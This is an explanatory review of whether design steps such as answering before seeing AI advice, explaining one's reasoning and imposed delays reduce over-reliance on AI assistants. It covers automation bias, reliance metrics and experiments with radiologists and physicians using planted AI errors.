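# Do human anchors, explain-back and cooldown steps reduce over-reliance on AI assistants in health care, tutoring and work?

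## What are human anchors, explain-back and cooldown steps meant to fix?

Human anchors, explain-back and cooldown steps are meant to reduce over-reliance on AI assistants, which means following AI advice that is wrong. Each adds a small step before a person accepts the assistant's advice. A human anchor has the person give their own answer first, explain-back has them write down a reason, and a cooldown step makes them wait. Over-reliance arises wherever an AI system advises and a doctor, a student or an employee decides. Some of these systems output a single label or risk score. Many newer ones are large language models (LLMs), which are trained to produce text and are the kind of AI behind chat assistants.

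An example in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* shows where the steps would fit. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. She takes his history, examines him, orders an ECG and blood tests, and then consults an AI system, as the department's guideline requires. Suppose the system wrongly diagnoses a heart attack and recommends an anti-clotting drug. The patient's pain came on suddenly and runs through to his back, and his blood pressure differs between his two arms. Together these signs point to a tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery out of the heart, and an anti-clotting drug could kill him. The doctor measured both blood pressures herself, but she may still accept the system's answer because the waiting room is full and the system is usually right.

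A human anchor hides the system's answer until she enters her own diagnosis. If she enters "aortic tear", the screen then shows two diagnoses that call for opposite treatments, and she has to choose between them. In the explain-back step, she must write in her own words why she accepts or rejects the system's answer. If she accepts it, her reason should account for the blood pressures, and she may notice that it doesn't. Finally, the cooldown step disables the order-signing button for a minute.

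These steps may not save the patient. If the clinician never learned that unequal blood pressure in the two arms suggests a tear in the aorta, she may enter "heart attack" herself, write a fluent reason for it, and spend the cooldown minute reading the next patient's chart.

### Why a person with the final say may add no protection

Over-reliance means following an assistant's advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behavior from trust, because a doctor can doubt an assistant and still follow it to save time. The opposite failure, under-reliance, means rejecting advice that is right, and can come from overconfidence or from distrust after the system's past errors. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. "Deference" means following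 advice, whether it is right or wrong.

In medicine, the cause of over-reliance is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet* uses Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, which covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong instruction, as the doctor does if she signs for the anti-clotting drug. An omission error is missing a problem because the system gave no alert, as when a prescribing program fails to flag a dangerous combination of drugs and nobody checks for one.

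Hospitals install such programs to add to the clinician's own checks, but according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the programs can end up replacing those checks. A more accurate program makes fewer mistakes, but it also increases automation bias, so the clinician is less ready for the mistakes that remain. Heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure, which are all normal in an emergency department, also increase the bias.

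The standard safeguard is a human-in-the-loop, a person who reviews or decides before the AI's output takes effect. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) covers 41 policy documents, of which 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine (Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation is the best known), 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. An agency can technically comply with a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Giving that person real authority is not enough either, because people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from the risk scores they receive, but often to detain defendants who would have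 been released under the score. The paper concludes that a rule requiring oversight can leave everyone less safe, because it reassures the public and takes pressure off the people who sell and adopt the system.

That is a strong conclusion, and the same paper mentions evidence against it from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. A reviewer can therefore add protection, but only if she checks the tool's answer and is able to recognise when it is wrong. The added steps mainly affect whether she checks.

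### Fast and slow thinking

Most designers of these steps start from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2). Fast thinking is useful. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that radiologists can detect abnormalities in an image with about 70% accuracy after seeing it for a fifth of a second. In diagnosis, fast thinking supplies the hypotheses and slow thinking checks them, but checking takes effort, which people avoid.

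*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applies this to AI advice. Buçinca and colleagues think users rarely read each of a system's explanations and spot the faulty ones, even though it had seemed reasonable to expect this. Instead, users form a general impression of how competent the system is and follow or ignore its advice on that basis. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Effort seems to be the main factor. Across five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem from scratch.

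If more information does not make people think, the interface has to do it another way. A cognitive forcing function is any design that makes a user think before accepting an output. Most of the steps discussed here are cognitive forcing functions, and they fall into three groups.

A human anchor ties the decision to human judgement, and it takes two forms. In the own-answer-first form, the user commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, so she thinks the problem through while there is no answer to copy. Buçinca and colleagues also expected that a user whose answer differed from the AI's would become curious about why. In the other form, a prompt suggests checking with a qualified person, which requires less reasoning from the user and adds someone else's.

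Explain-back requires the user to state the reasoning in her own words before going on. This exposes gaps in her understanding that she could miss if she only had to recognise a plausible argument. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied variants of it to office work. They asked people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, or to work out what would change if one of its steps were different.

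A cooldown step is an imposed delay before advice appears or before the user can accept it, or a prompt to take a break from the assistant. While waiting for advice to appear, users may form a guess that they can then test the AI's explanation against. This is similar to asking them for their own answer first, except that they don't have to type it. If the delay comes after they have read the advice, they can only use the time to move away from it.

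"Human anchor" is not an established research term, so searching for it turns up little. Researchers have published most of the relevant evidence under "cognitive forcing functions", "AI as second opinion", "self-explanation" and "friction", a loose term for anything that slows a user down, even an extra click.

### Anchoring, and who answers first

The word "anchor" is also awkward, because in psychology an anchor is usually something that misleads. Anchoring is the tendency of judgements to stay close to the first figure or answer a person sees. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained in 1974 that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon, at the first value that seems plausible. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat an AI's answer as such an anchor. They add that stopping early can be a reasonable trade of accuracy for time,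 which is why people do it more when they are busy.

Their model makes the effect easy to see. For a choice between two diagnoses, it gives the doctor's final odds as a product:

final odds = (odds from the findings)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (odds she started with)^γ

A perfectly rational doctor has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring on the AI means that β is greater than 1, so the AI's answer counts for more than it should. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the doctor seeing the patient with chest pain starts with no leaning either way. Her examination favours a tear over a heart attack by 4 to 1, and the AI's answer, weighted by its true reliability, favours a heart attack by 3 to 1. If β is 1, the odds are 4 to 3 for a tear, and she rejects the AI's answer. If β is 2, the AI's 3 counts as 9, so the odds become 9 to 4 for a heart attack, and she signs off on the AI's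 answer.

Own-answer-first is meant to keep β down by hiding the AI's answer while she forms an opinion. But her own answer may then become the anchor. In the model, this is confirmation bias, a γ greater than 1. Suppose that with another patient she leans 2 to 1 towards the wrong diagnosis, the findings favour neither diagnosis, and the AI favours the right one by 3 to 1. If γ is 1, she switches to the right diagnosis, by odds of 3 to 2, but if γ is 2, she keeps the wrong one, by 4 to 3.

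*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found something similar among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings together with the image, and the other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. The radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, the group that saw its findings immediately did slightly better, but over-reliance on its errors limited the gain. Answering first had another drawback: when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a diagnosis first, one form of human anchor, had therefore weakened another, consulting a colleague. The sample was small, but the participants were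 professionals doing a version of their daily work, which is rare in this research.

### Origins in medicine and teaching

Doctors were trying to interrupt their own fast thinking long before they had AI advice. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) proposed teaching emergency physicians to monitor their own reasoning and apply set strategies against known pitfalls. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) ranked forcing functions by strength. A strong one is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody can give one by mistake. "If this, then this" rules are weaker, and gentle nudges are weaker still. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which a clinician stops to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis, belong to the same tradition. In much of this work, clinicians have to remember to apply the rules. The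 AI versions mainly add software that can prompt them to do so.

Explain-back has a separate origin in a teaching method called self-explanation, in which students work through a solved problem and say in their own words why each step follows. The method is meant to help students learn, and catching a wrong answer is at most a by-product. Some AI tools for novice programmers have the same purpose. Ghosh and colleagues describe one that has learners explain their reasoning before they receive any AI-written code.

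Research on debiasing in medicine gives some reason for caution. Croskerry and colleagues called debiasing "an inexact science", and researchers still disagree about what it should target. A common account, described in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, is that fast reasoning produces biases that cause diagnostic errors, so slowing down would prevent them. The rival account is that the errors come from gaps in knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to a comparable degree and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results. If that is right, forcing steps can help only so much, because they can make the doctor use what she knows about unequal blood pressures but cannot teach it to her in the minute before she signs.

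### Less deference, better decisions, better unaided performance

People who report that one of these steps "works" may mean any of three results, and a step can produce one without the others.

Less deference means that people follow the AI less often. This is the easiest result to get, because anything that makes advice harder to accept tends to lower acceptance, but it has no value by itself. If a doctor follows an AI's advice on 100 cases and the AI is right on 80, she gets 80 right. Suppose an added step then leads her to reject the advice in 20 cases, and she answers correctly in the ten where the AI was wrong but incorrectly in the ten where it was right. Her over-reliance has halved, because she now follows wrong advice in 10 cases instead of 20, but she still gets 80 right because the ten correct answers she gains are offset by the ten she loses.

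Better decisions mean more accurate final answers across all cases, including those where the AI was right. Users have to become more selective about when to follow the AI, and general suspicion is not enough. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance on the AI in one part of the task without raising overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is normally what matters to a hospital, because a doctor's independent thinking doesn't help the patient if the diagnosis is wrong.

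Better unaided performance means that people do better after the AI is taken away, which researchers check with an unaided test. It can change independently of the quality of assisted decisions. A student with a perfect AI tutor could follow every answer, never over-rely by the definition above, and learn nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system do one's thinking. Schools care most about unaided performance, but it matters to clinics too. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop.

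## How is over-reliance measured, and what counts as an improvement?

To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which advice is wrong, so they usually choose the wrong advice in advance. In the standard experiment, participants work through cases with AI advice, and the researchers include wrong advice in some cases without telling participants which. Half the participants, chosen at random, use an interface with the added step, and the other half use the same interface without it. The researchers then score the cases with wrong advice separately from those with right advice.

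Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical experiment of this kind, although it tested explanations rather than a forcing step. They paid 200 people online to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. For each review, participants answered alone, saw the AI's verdict and then answered again. Half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. The AI normally classified 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers selected the 16 reviews so that it was wrong about eight. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, but also made the AI look much less reliable than it was.

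Scoring responses to right and wrong advice separately matters because an overall score can improve even when people get no better at spotting wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and by 3.8 points with another. Yet participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

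### Answering once or twice

In a one-stage test, participants see the case and the advice together and answer once. In a two-stage test, they answer before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

A one-stage test can't show whether a doctor who gives the same diagnosis as the AI followed its advice or reached the diagnosis herself. The difference matters for blame as well as for measurement. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish an AI that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis from one that repeats a mistake she would have made anyway. Two-stage answering separates these cases because it records her diagnosis before she sees the advice.

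Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, give a second reason for using it. Their 400 participants were online workers with no stake in the questions. Such people may copy any advice already on the screen, so a one-stage test can make over-reliance look higher than it would be among people who care about the task.

However, answering before seeing the AI's answer is itself one of the steps under study, and every participant in a two-stage experiment does it, including those in the control group. A two-stage test of whether a warning label reduces over-reliance therefore compares answering first plus a warning with answering first alone. If answering first makes people defer less, the control group already over-relies less than ordinary users would, which leaves the warning less to correct. A clinic whose software shows the AI's answer immediately can't assume that the warning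 would have the same effect.

A two-stage test also can't show whether answering before seeing the AI's advice helps, because both groups do it. Testing that requires a control group that sees the advice immediately, like the one Fogliato and colleagues used with their veterinary radiologists. But the control group gives no first answers, so the researchers can't tell which of its members changed their minds. They can partly make up for this by adding a third group that works without the AI, to show how many people would have got each case right by themselves.

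### The formulas

The simplest measures need only the final answer:

over-reliance rate = wrong-advice cases where the person follows the advice ÷ all wrong-advice cases

under-reliance rate = right-advice cases where the person rejects the advice ÷ all right-advice cases

Two-stage answering lets researchers measure reliance more exactly. The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues count only the four in which the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, or the reverse.

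| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Scored on the final answer alone | Scored by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
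| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

From these four combinations they calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the final answer is right ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

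relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the final answer is right ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start with a wrong answer correct it after getting good advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often people who start with the right answer keep it after getting bad advice. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

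These ratios can give a different picture from the over-reliance rate. Suppose a doctor receives wrong advice from an AI in 20 cases. In ten of them, her first diagnosis is right, and she keeps it in seven and abandons it in three. In the other ten, she makes the same mistake as the AI and sticks with it. Her relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%, which is fairly good, but her over-reliance rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%, which looks bad. The difference comes from the ten cases she would have got wrong without the AI, and training would probably help her with those more than a forcing step would.

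In the hotel-review experiment, participants without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. They mostly kept their first answers, so their main problem was under-reliance. Explanations raised relative AI reliance to 39% and left relative self-reliance about the same, at 69%.

Improving one ratio can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed the features behind a prediction. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive even when it was wrong. A study that reported only one ratio could therefore present the same design as a success or a failure, depending on which ratio it chose.

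When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a percentage risk, people can follow advice part of the way. Researchers then use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Bo and colleagues used this measure when people guessed how many beans were in a jar. One jar held 856 jellybeans. If someone first guesses 600, sees advice of 900 and settles on 750, her weight of advice is 150 ÷ 300, or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if her first guess equals the advice.

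Weight of advice measures how far someone moved toward the advice, but not whether they should have. For numerical estimates, that depends on their first guess. Advice of 700 is too low for this jar, but it helps someone who first guessed 500 and hurts someone who first guessed 850. Researchers therefore also need to compare how far the first and final answers were from the truth.

All of these measures work only if the AI gives one answer and someone knows whether it is right. Conversations with a chat assistant often don't meet these conditions. The assistant may argue for both options, or give a correct recommendation with a bad argument, and a user may accept the argument but reject the recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest alternatives. For writing, researchers can measure how much of the assistant's text survives in the final version. For factual questions, they can plant errors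 and record whether users open the sources or ask follow-up questions. For personal advice, they can check later whether users achieved what they wanted. These measures would suit current assistants better, but they are harder to compare between studies than an error rate.

Researchers haven't agreed on a standard way to measure reliance, even for simple tasks. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and only 22 papers met their criteria. Of these, 20 used an answering process with two or more steps. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 papers, while ten used relative AI reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, which makes it harder to judge forcing steps because their main drawback would be under-reliance.

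### Why trust scores and override rates are not enough

Questionnaires are an easy way to study reliance, but they measure attitudes such as trust, which can differ from what people do. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw explanations accepted correct advice noticeably more often than those who didn't, even though average trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups (4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without).

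Questionnaire scores are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also agreed with it more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The scores therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement, which makes them a poor guide to what any one person will do. They also predicted agreement in general, which is often correct, rather than over-reliance specifically.

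For the same reason, neither the agreement rate nor its opposite, the override rate, can replace the measures above. Companies and hospitals like these rates because software can record them without anyone having to determine the right answers. An example with invented figures shows what the rates can hide. Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 80.

| | Without the step | With the step |
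|---|---|---|
| Right final answers when the AI is right (80 cases) | 76 | 70 |
| Right final answers when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 6 | 12 |
| All right final answers | 82 | 82 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 40% |
| Override rate | 10% | 22% |

Here the 12 extra overrides are split evenly between wrong and right advice, so over-reliance falls but accuracy doesn't change, as in the earlier example of a doctor's 100 cases. Accuracy would have risen to 94% if all 12 had been in wrong-advice cases, and fallen to 70% if all 12 had been in right-advice cases. A manager who knows only that overrides went from 10% to 22% can't tell which of these happened.

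### How the AI's error rate changes the result

The step in this example comes out even because the AI is wrong in 20% of cases. To see what would happen with a better or worse AI, let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Let g be the gain in accuracy when the advice is wrong, and l the loss in accuracy when it is right. The gain applies to a share e of all cases and the loss applies to the rest, so:

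change in accuracy = e·g − (1 − e)·l

In the example, people went from 6 to 12 right answers out of 20 when the AI was wrong, so g is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.30. They went from 76 to 70 out of 80 when it was right, so l is 6 ÷ 80, or 0.075. Setting the change to zero and solving for e gives the break-even point:

break-even error rate = l ÷ (g + l) = 0.075 ÷ 0.375 = 20%

The step improves accuracy if the AI is wrong more often than this and reduces it if the AI is wrong less often.

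| AI's error rate | Change in accuracy from the step |
|---|---|
| 5% | −5.6 points |
| 14% | −2.3 points |
| 20% | 0 |
| 40% | +7.5 points |
| 50% | +11.3 points |

In an experiment designed like the hotel-review one, with half of the advice wrong, people would gain about 11 points from this step, but they would lose about 2 points if they used it with the same AI at its normal error rate of 14%. Trials with many planted errors therefore overstate the benefit of a step that people will use with an accurate AI. They understate the benefit of features that make people follow the AI more, such as the explanations that Schemmer and colleagues tested, because following the AI is worth less when its advice is often wrong.

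Researchers plant so many errors to keep their studies short. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a participant would have to work through about 160 cases to see eight errors, and few people would do that carefully for a small payment. A reasonable compromise is to plant many errors but report g and l separately, so that a hospital or school can put its own AI's error rate into the formula.

The result would still be an estimate, because g and l may change with the error rate. People learn to be suspicious when they often see errors, and may stop checking when they almost never see one. With a very accurate AI, a step might therefore have more over-reliance to correct, or people might click through it without thinking. Finding out which is more likely would require a trial with a realistic error rate.

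The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the doctor with the chest-pain patient accepts a wrong diagnosis from the AI, the drug could kill him. If she rejects a correct one, he may face an unnecessary scan and a delay. At an error rate of 5%, the step in the example prevents 1.5 wrong acceptances per 100 cases and causes about 7.1 wrong rejections. The step is still worth having if a wrong acceptance is at least five times as harmful as a wrong rejection, before counting the time it takes. That may well be true for chest pain but probably isn't for spelling suggestions.

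### The choice of baseline

Comparing people with and without a step shows whether the step helps, but not whether the person and the AI do better together than one of them would alone, and in many assisted decisions they don't.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores (unrelated to the g in the formula above). On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

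The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone, by 0.46, when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments didn't randomly assign skill, but it fits the earlier point that a forcing step can't supply knowledge that someone lacks.

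The meta-analysis is of limited use for judging any one system, because results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although that gain could have been chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that experiments showing AI to help people were more likely to be published, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

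Schemmer and colleagues use the stricter baseline in their definition, so people rely appropriately only if they and the AI together do better than either alone. This is a sensible target, but planted errors can make it too easy to reach. In their experiment, participants who were given explanations got 56% of the reviews right, compared with 54% in their own first answers. The AI got 50% of the selected reviews right, so the combination beat both. Someone who copied the AI on ordinary reviews could expect to get 86% right.

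A trial of a forcing step should therefore ideally report accuracy for people alone, the AI alone, people with the AI, and people with the AI and the step. If the step raises the accuracy of people using the AI but they still do worse than the AI alone, it has made human review less harmful, but the review still lowers accuracy. There can still be good reasons to keep a person involved. The law may require it, or people may be able to catch rare errors that have very serious consequences but little effect on average accuracy.

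### Unaided and delayed tests

None of these measures shows what people can do without the AI, so researchers need an unaided test. In a typical design, one group practises with the AI, a second practises with the AI and the added step, and a third practises without AI. All three then take the same test without help. Without the third group, a step that only reduced the AI's harm to learning could appear to teach people something. The test should also use new questions, since people can remember the answers to questions they have already seen.

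In a two-stage experiment, people answer each case before and after seeing the AI's advice. If their first answers become more accurate from case to case, they may be learning. But these answers may understate how well people would do without AI. They know help is coming, so they may not try very hard, and this loss of effort could be larger in some designs than in others.

The timing of a test also matters, because one given straight after practice may pick up what people still have in mind, while a school wants to know what they can do at the end of term. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring results after days or weeks when the consequences of advice take that long to appear. They also cite randomised experiments in which people who had written with an LLM went on producing less varied ideas after they had lost access to it. Raees and Papangelis report that studies of reliance rarely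 measure loss of skill and mostly examine single sessions, so they can't show how reliance changes as people get used to a system.

### Vignettes and live use

Most medical experiments on AI advice use vignettes, which are written cases used in place of real patients. Everyone sees the same case, and the researchers know the right answer and can plant a dangerous error without hurting anyone. In live use, researchers can't ethically plant such errors, and the correct diagnosis may become clear only weeks later, if ever.

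But a vignette also removes many of the causes of over-reliance. The doctor in the emergency department has to decide whether to measure blood pressure in both arms, whereas the vignette gives her both readings. She has no waiting room to worry about, and she knows she is being tested, which probably makes her more careful. But no patient will suffer if she is careless. Because these differences have opposite effects, a result from vignettes could overstate or understate over-reliance in practice. An added step may also seem more effective in a single session than after doctors have seen it two hundred times.

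The participants are often a bigger problem than the cases. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used members of the public or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Studies of online workers can show something about how people in general respond to advice, but these workers don't have a clinician's knowledge or responsibilities. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people working with AI tended to do better than either alone only when the people were better at the task than the AI, so results from novices may not apply to experts. Small payments for correct answers, like the 12 cents per review that Schemmer and colleagues offered, give participants some reason to try, but much less than professionals have in their work.

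### Small samples and repeated answers

A sample in this research can be small because the experiment has few participants, like the study of 19 veterinary radiologists, or because each participant sees only a few cases. Bo and colleagues had 400 participants, but each answered just four questions, two on logical reasoning and two on beans, so the results may depend on peculiarities of those questions. Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments with 15 to 500 test items and averaged their results by the usual method, which does not account for this difference.

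Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance make the problem worse because each uses only some of the cases. In the hotel-review experiment, each person received wrong advice on eight reviews and was right at first on roughly half of them. Each person's relative self-reliance was therefore based on about four answers, and one answer could change it by 25 points. This may be partly why estimates are often imprecise. In the study mentioned earlier, example-based explanations could have increased relative AI reliance by anything from 0.3% to 32.9%.

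A large apparent effect can also be uncertain. If over-reliance falls from 70% to 40%, as in the worked example, but each figure comes from only 20 independent decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 59 percentage points. The step might have had almost no effect or a very large one.

Decisions by the same person are not independent either. Someone who defers to the AI on one review will probably defer on the next, so 16 answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from 16 people. If 100 people give 16 answers each and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the 1,600 answers are worth about as much as 640 independent ones. Ignoring this makes it easier to mistake chance differences for real effects. Answers to the same case are also correlated, because one unusually convincing piece of wrong advice can fool everyone who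 sees it.

Some experiments have each person work both with and without the step. This keeps differences between people out of the comparison, so researchers need fewer participants, which helps when those participants are busy doctors. But someone who has just explained her reasoning on ten cases may keep doing so silently once it is no longer required, which would make the step seem to have little effect. She may also have learned by then how often the AI is wrong. Randomising the order spreads these effects across both conditions but doesn't remove them. Using separate groups avoids the problem but requires more people.

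## Does a human reviewer catch the AI's mistakes without any added step?

In experiments with planted errors, reviewers who get no added step miss many of them. Professional experience reduces this problem but doesn't always eliminate it. How often reviewers miss errors in live use is much less clear, because researchers have mostly measured other things, such as how often reviewers approve the AI's output. An added step can only prevent errors that reviewers would otherwise miss, so its possible benefit depends on how many they miss without it.

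### Radiologists reading scans

In the older benchmark, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the 40 that followed, 12 were wrong.

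| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Out of 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist therefore rated two or three correctly, and a very experienced one rated five or six. The gap was clearest when the suggested category was more alarming than the true one. On the researchers' measure of how far these suggestions shifted the ratings, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 and very experienced ones 1.2.

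The table makes the effect look somewhat larger than it probably was. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The experiment also included no readings without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves. It was probably fewer than 80%, since they rated only about 80% correctly when the suggestions were correct. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the readings. He concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment can't show how often it misleads them in routine screening.

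In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with the false markings. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both cases, so the false markings don't seem to have affected them.

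With about three readers in each group, one unusually careful expert could have produced that last result. But experts could also plausibly do better here than with the mammograms, because a marking on a scan points to one spot, which they can look at and recognise as a harmless variation. Checking a BI-RADS category means more or less reading the mammogram again, since the category is a judgement about the whole image.

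An AI can also mislead a reviewer by marking nothing. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without the AI. Readers also looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site. These omission errors are a problem for any step that asks people to question the AI's advice, because the reader has no marking to question or explain.

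Radiologists may often follow an AI when it is wrong and still find more cancers with it, provided it is rarely wrong. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, some of which the radiologists had presumably missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not test how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

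### Doctors trained to check a chatbot

In comments that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published about the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested that designers show how probable each of the AI's outputs is, and that hospitals teach users how the system reasons or make them feel accountable for their decisions. Training is the cheapest of these for most hospitals, and a randomised trial has studied doctors who had already received it.

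Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional sources. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors and left all six unchanged for the rest. Three doctors who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

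Doctors who received the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with the unchanged recommendations also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. NEJM AI published the trial in 2026, and the same team later tested an on-screen nudge as a remedy.

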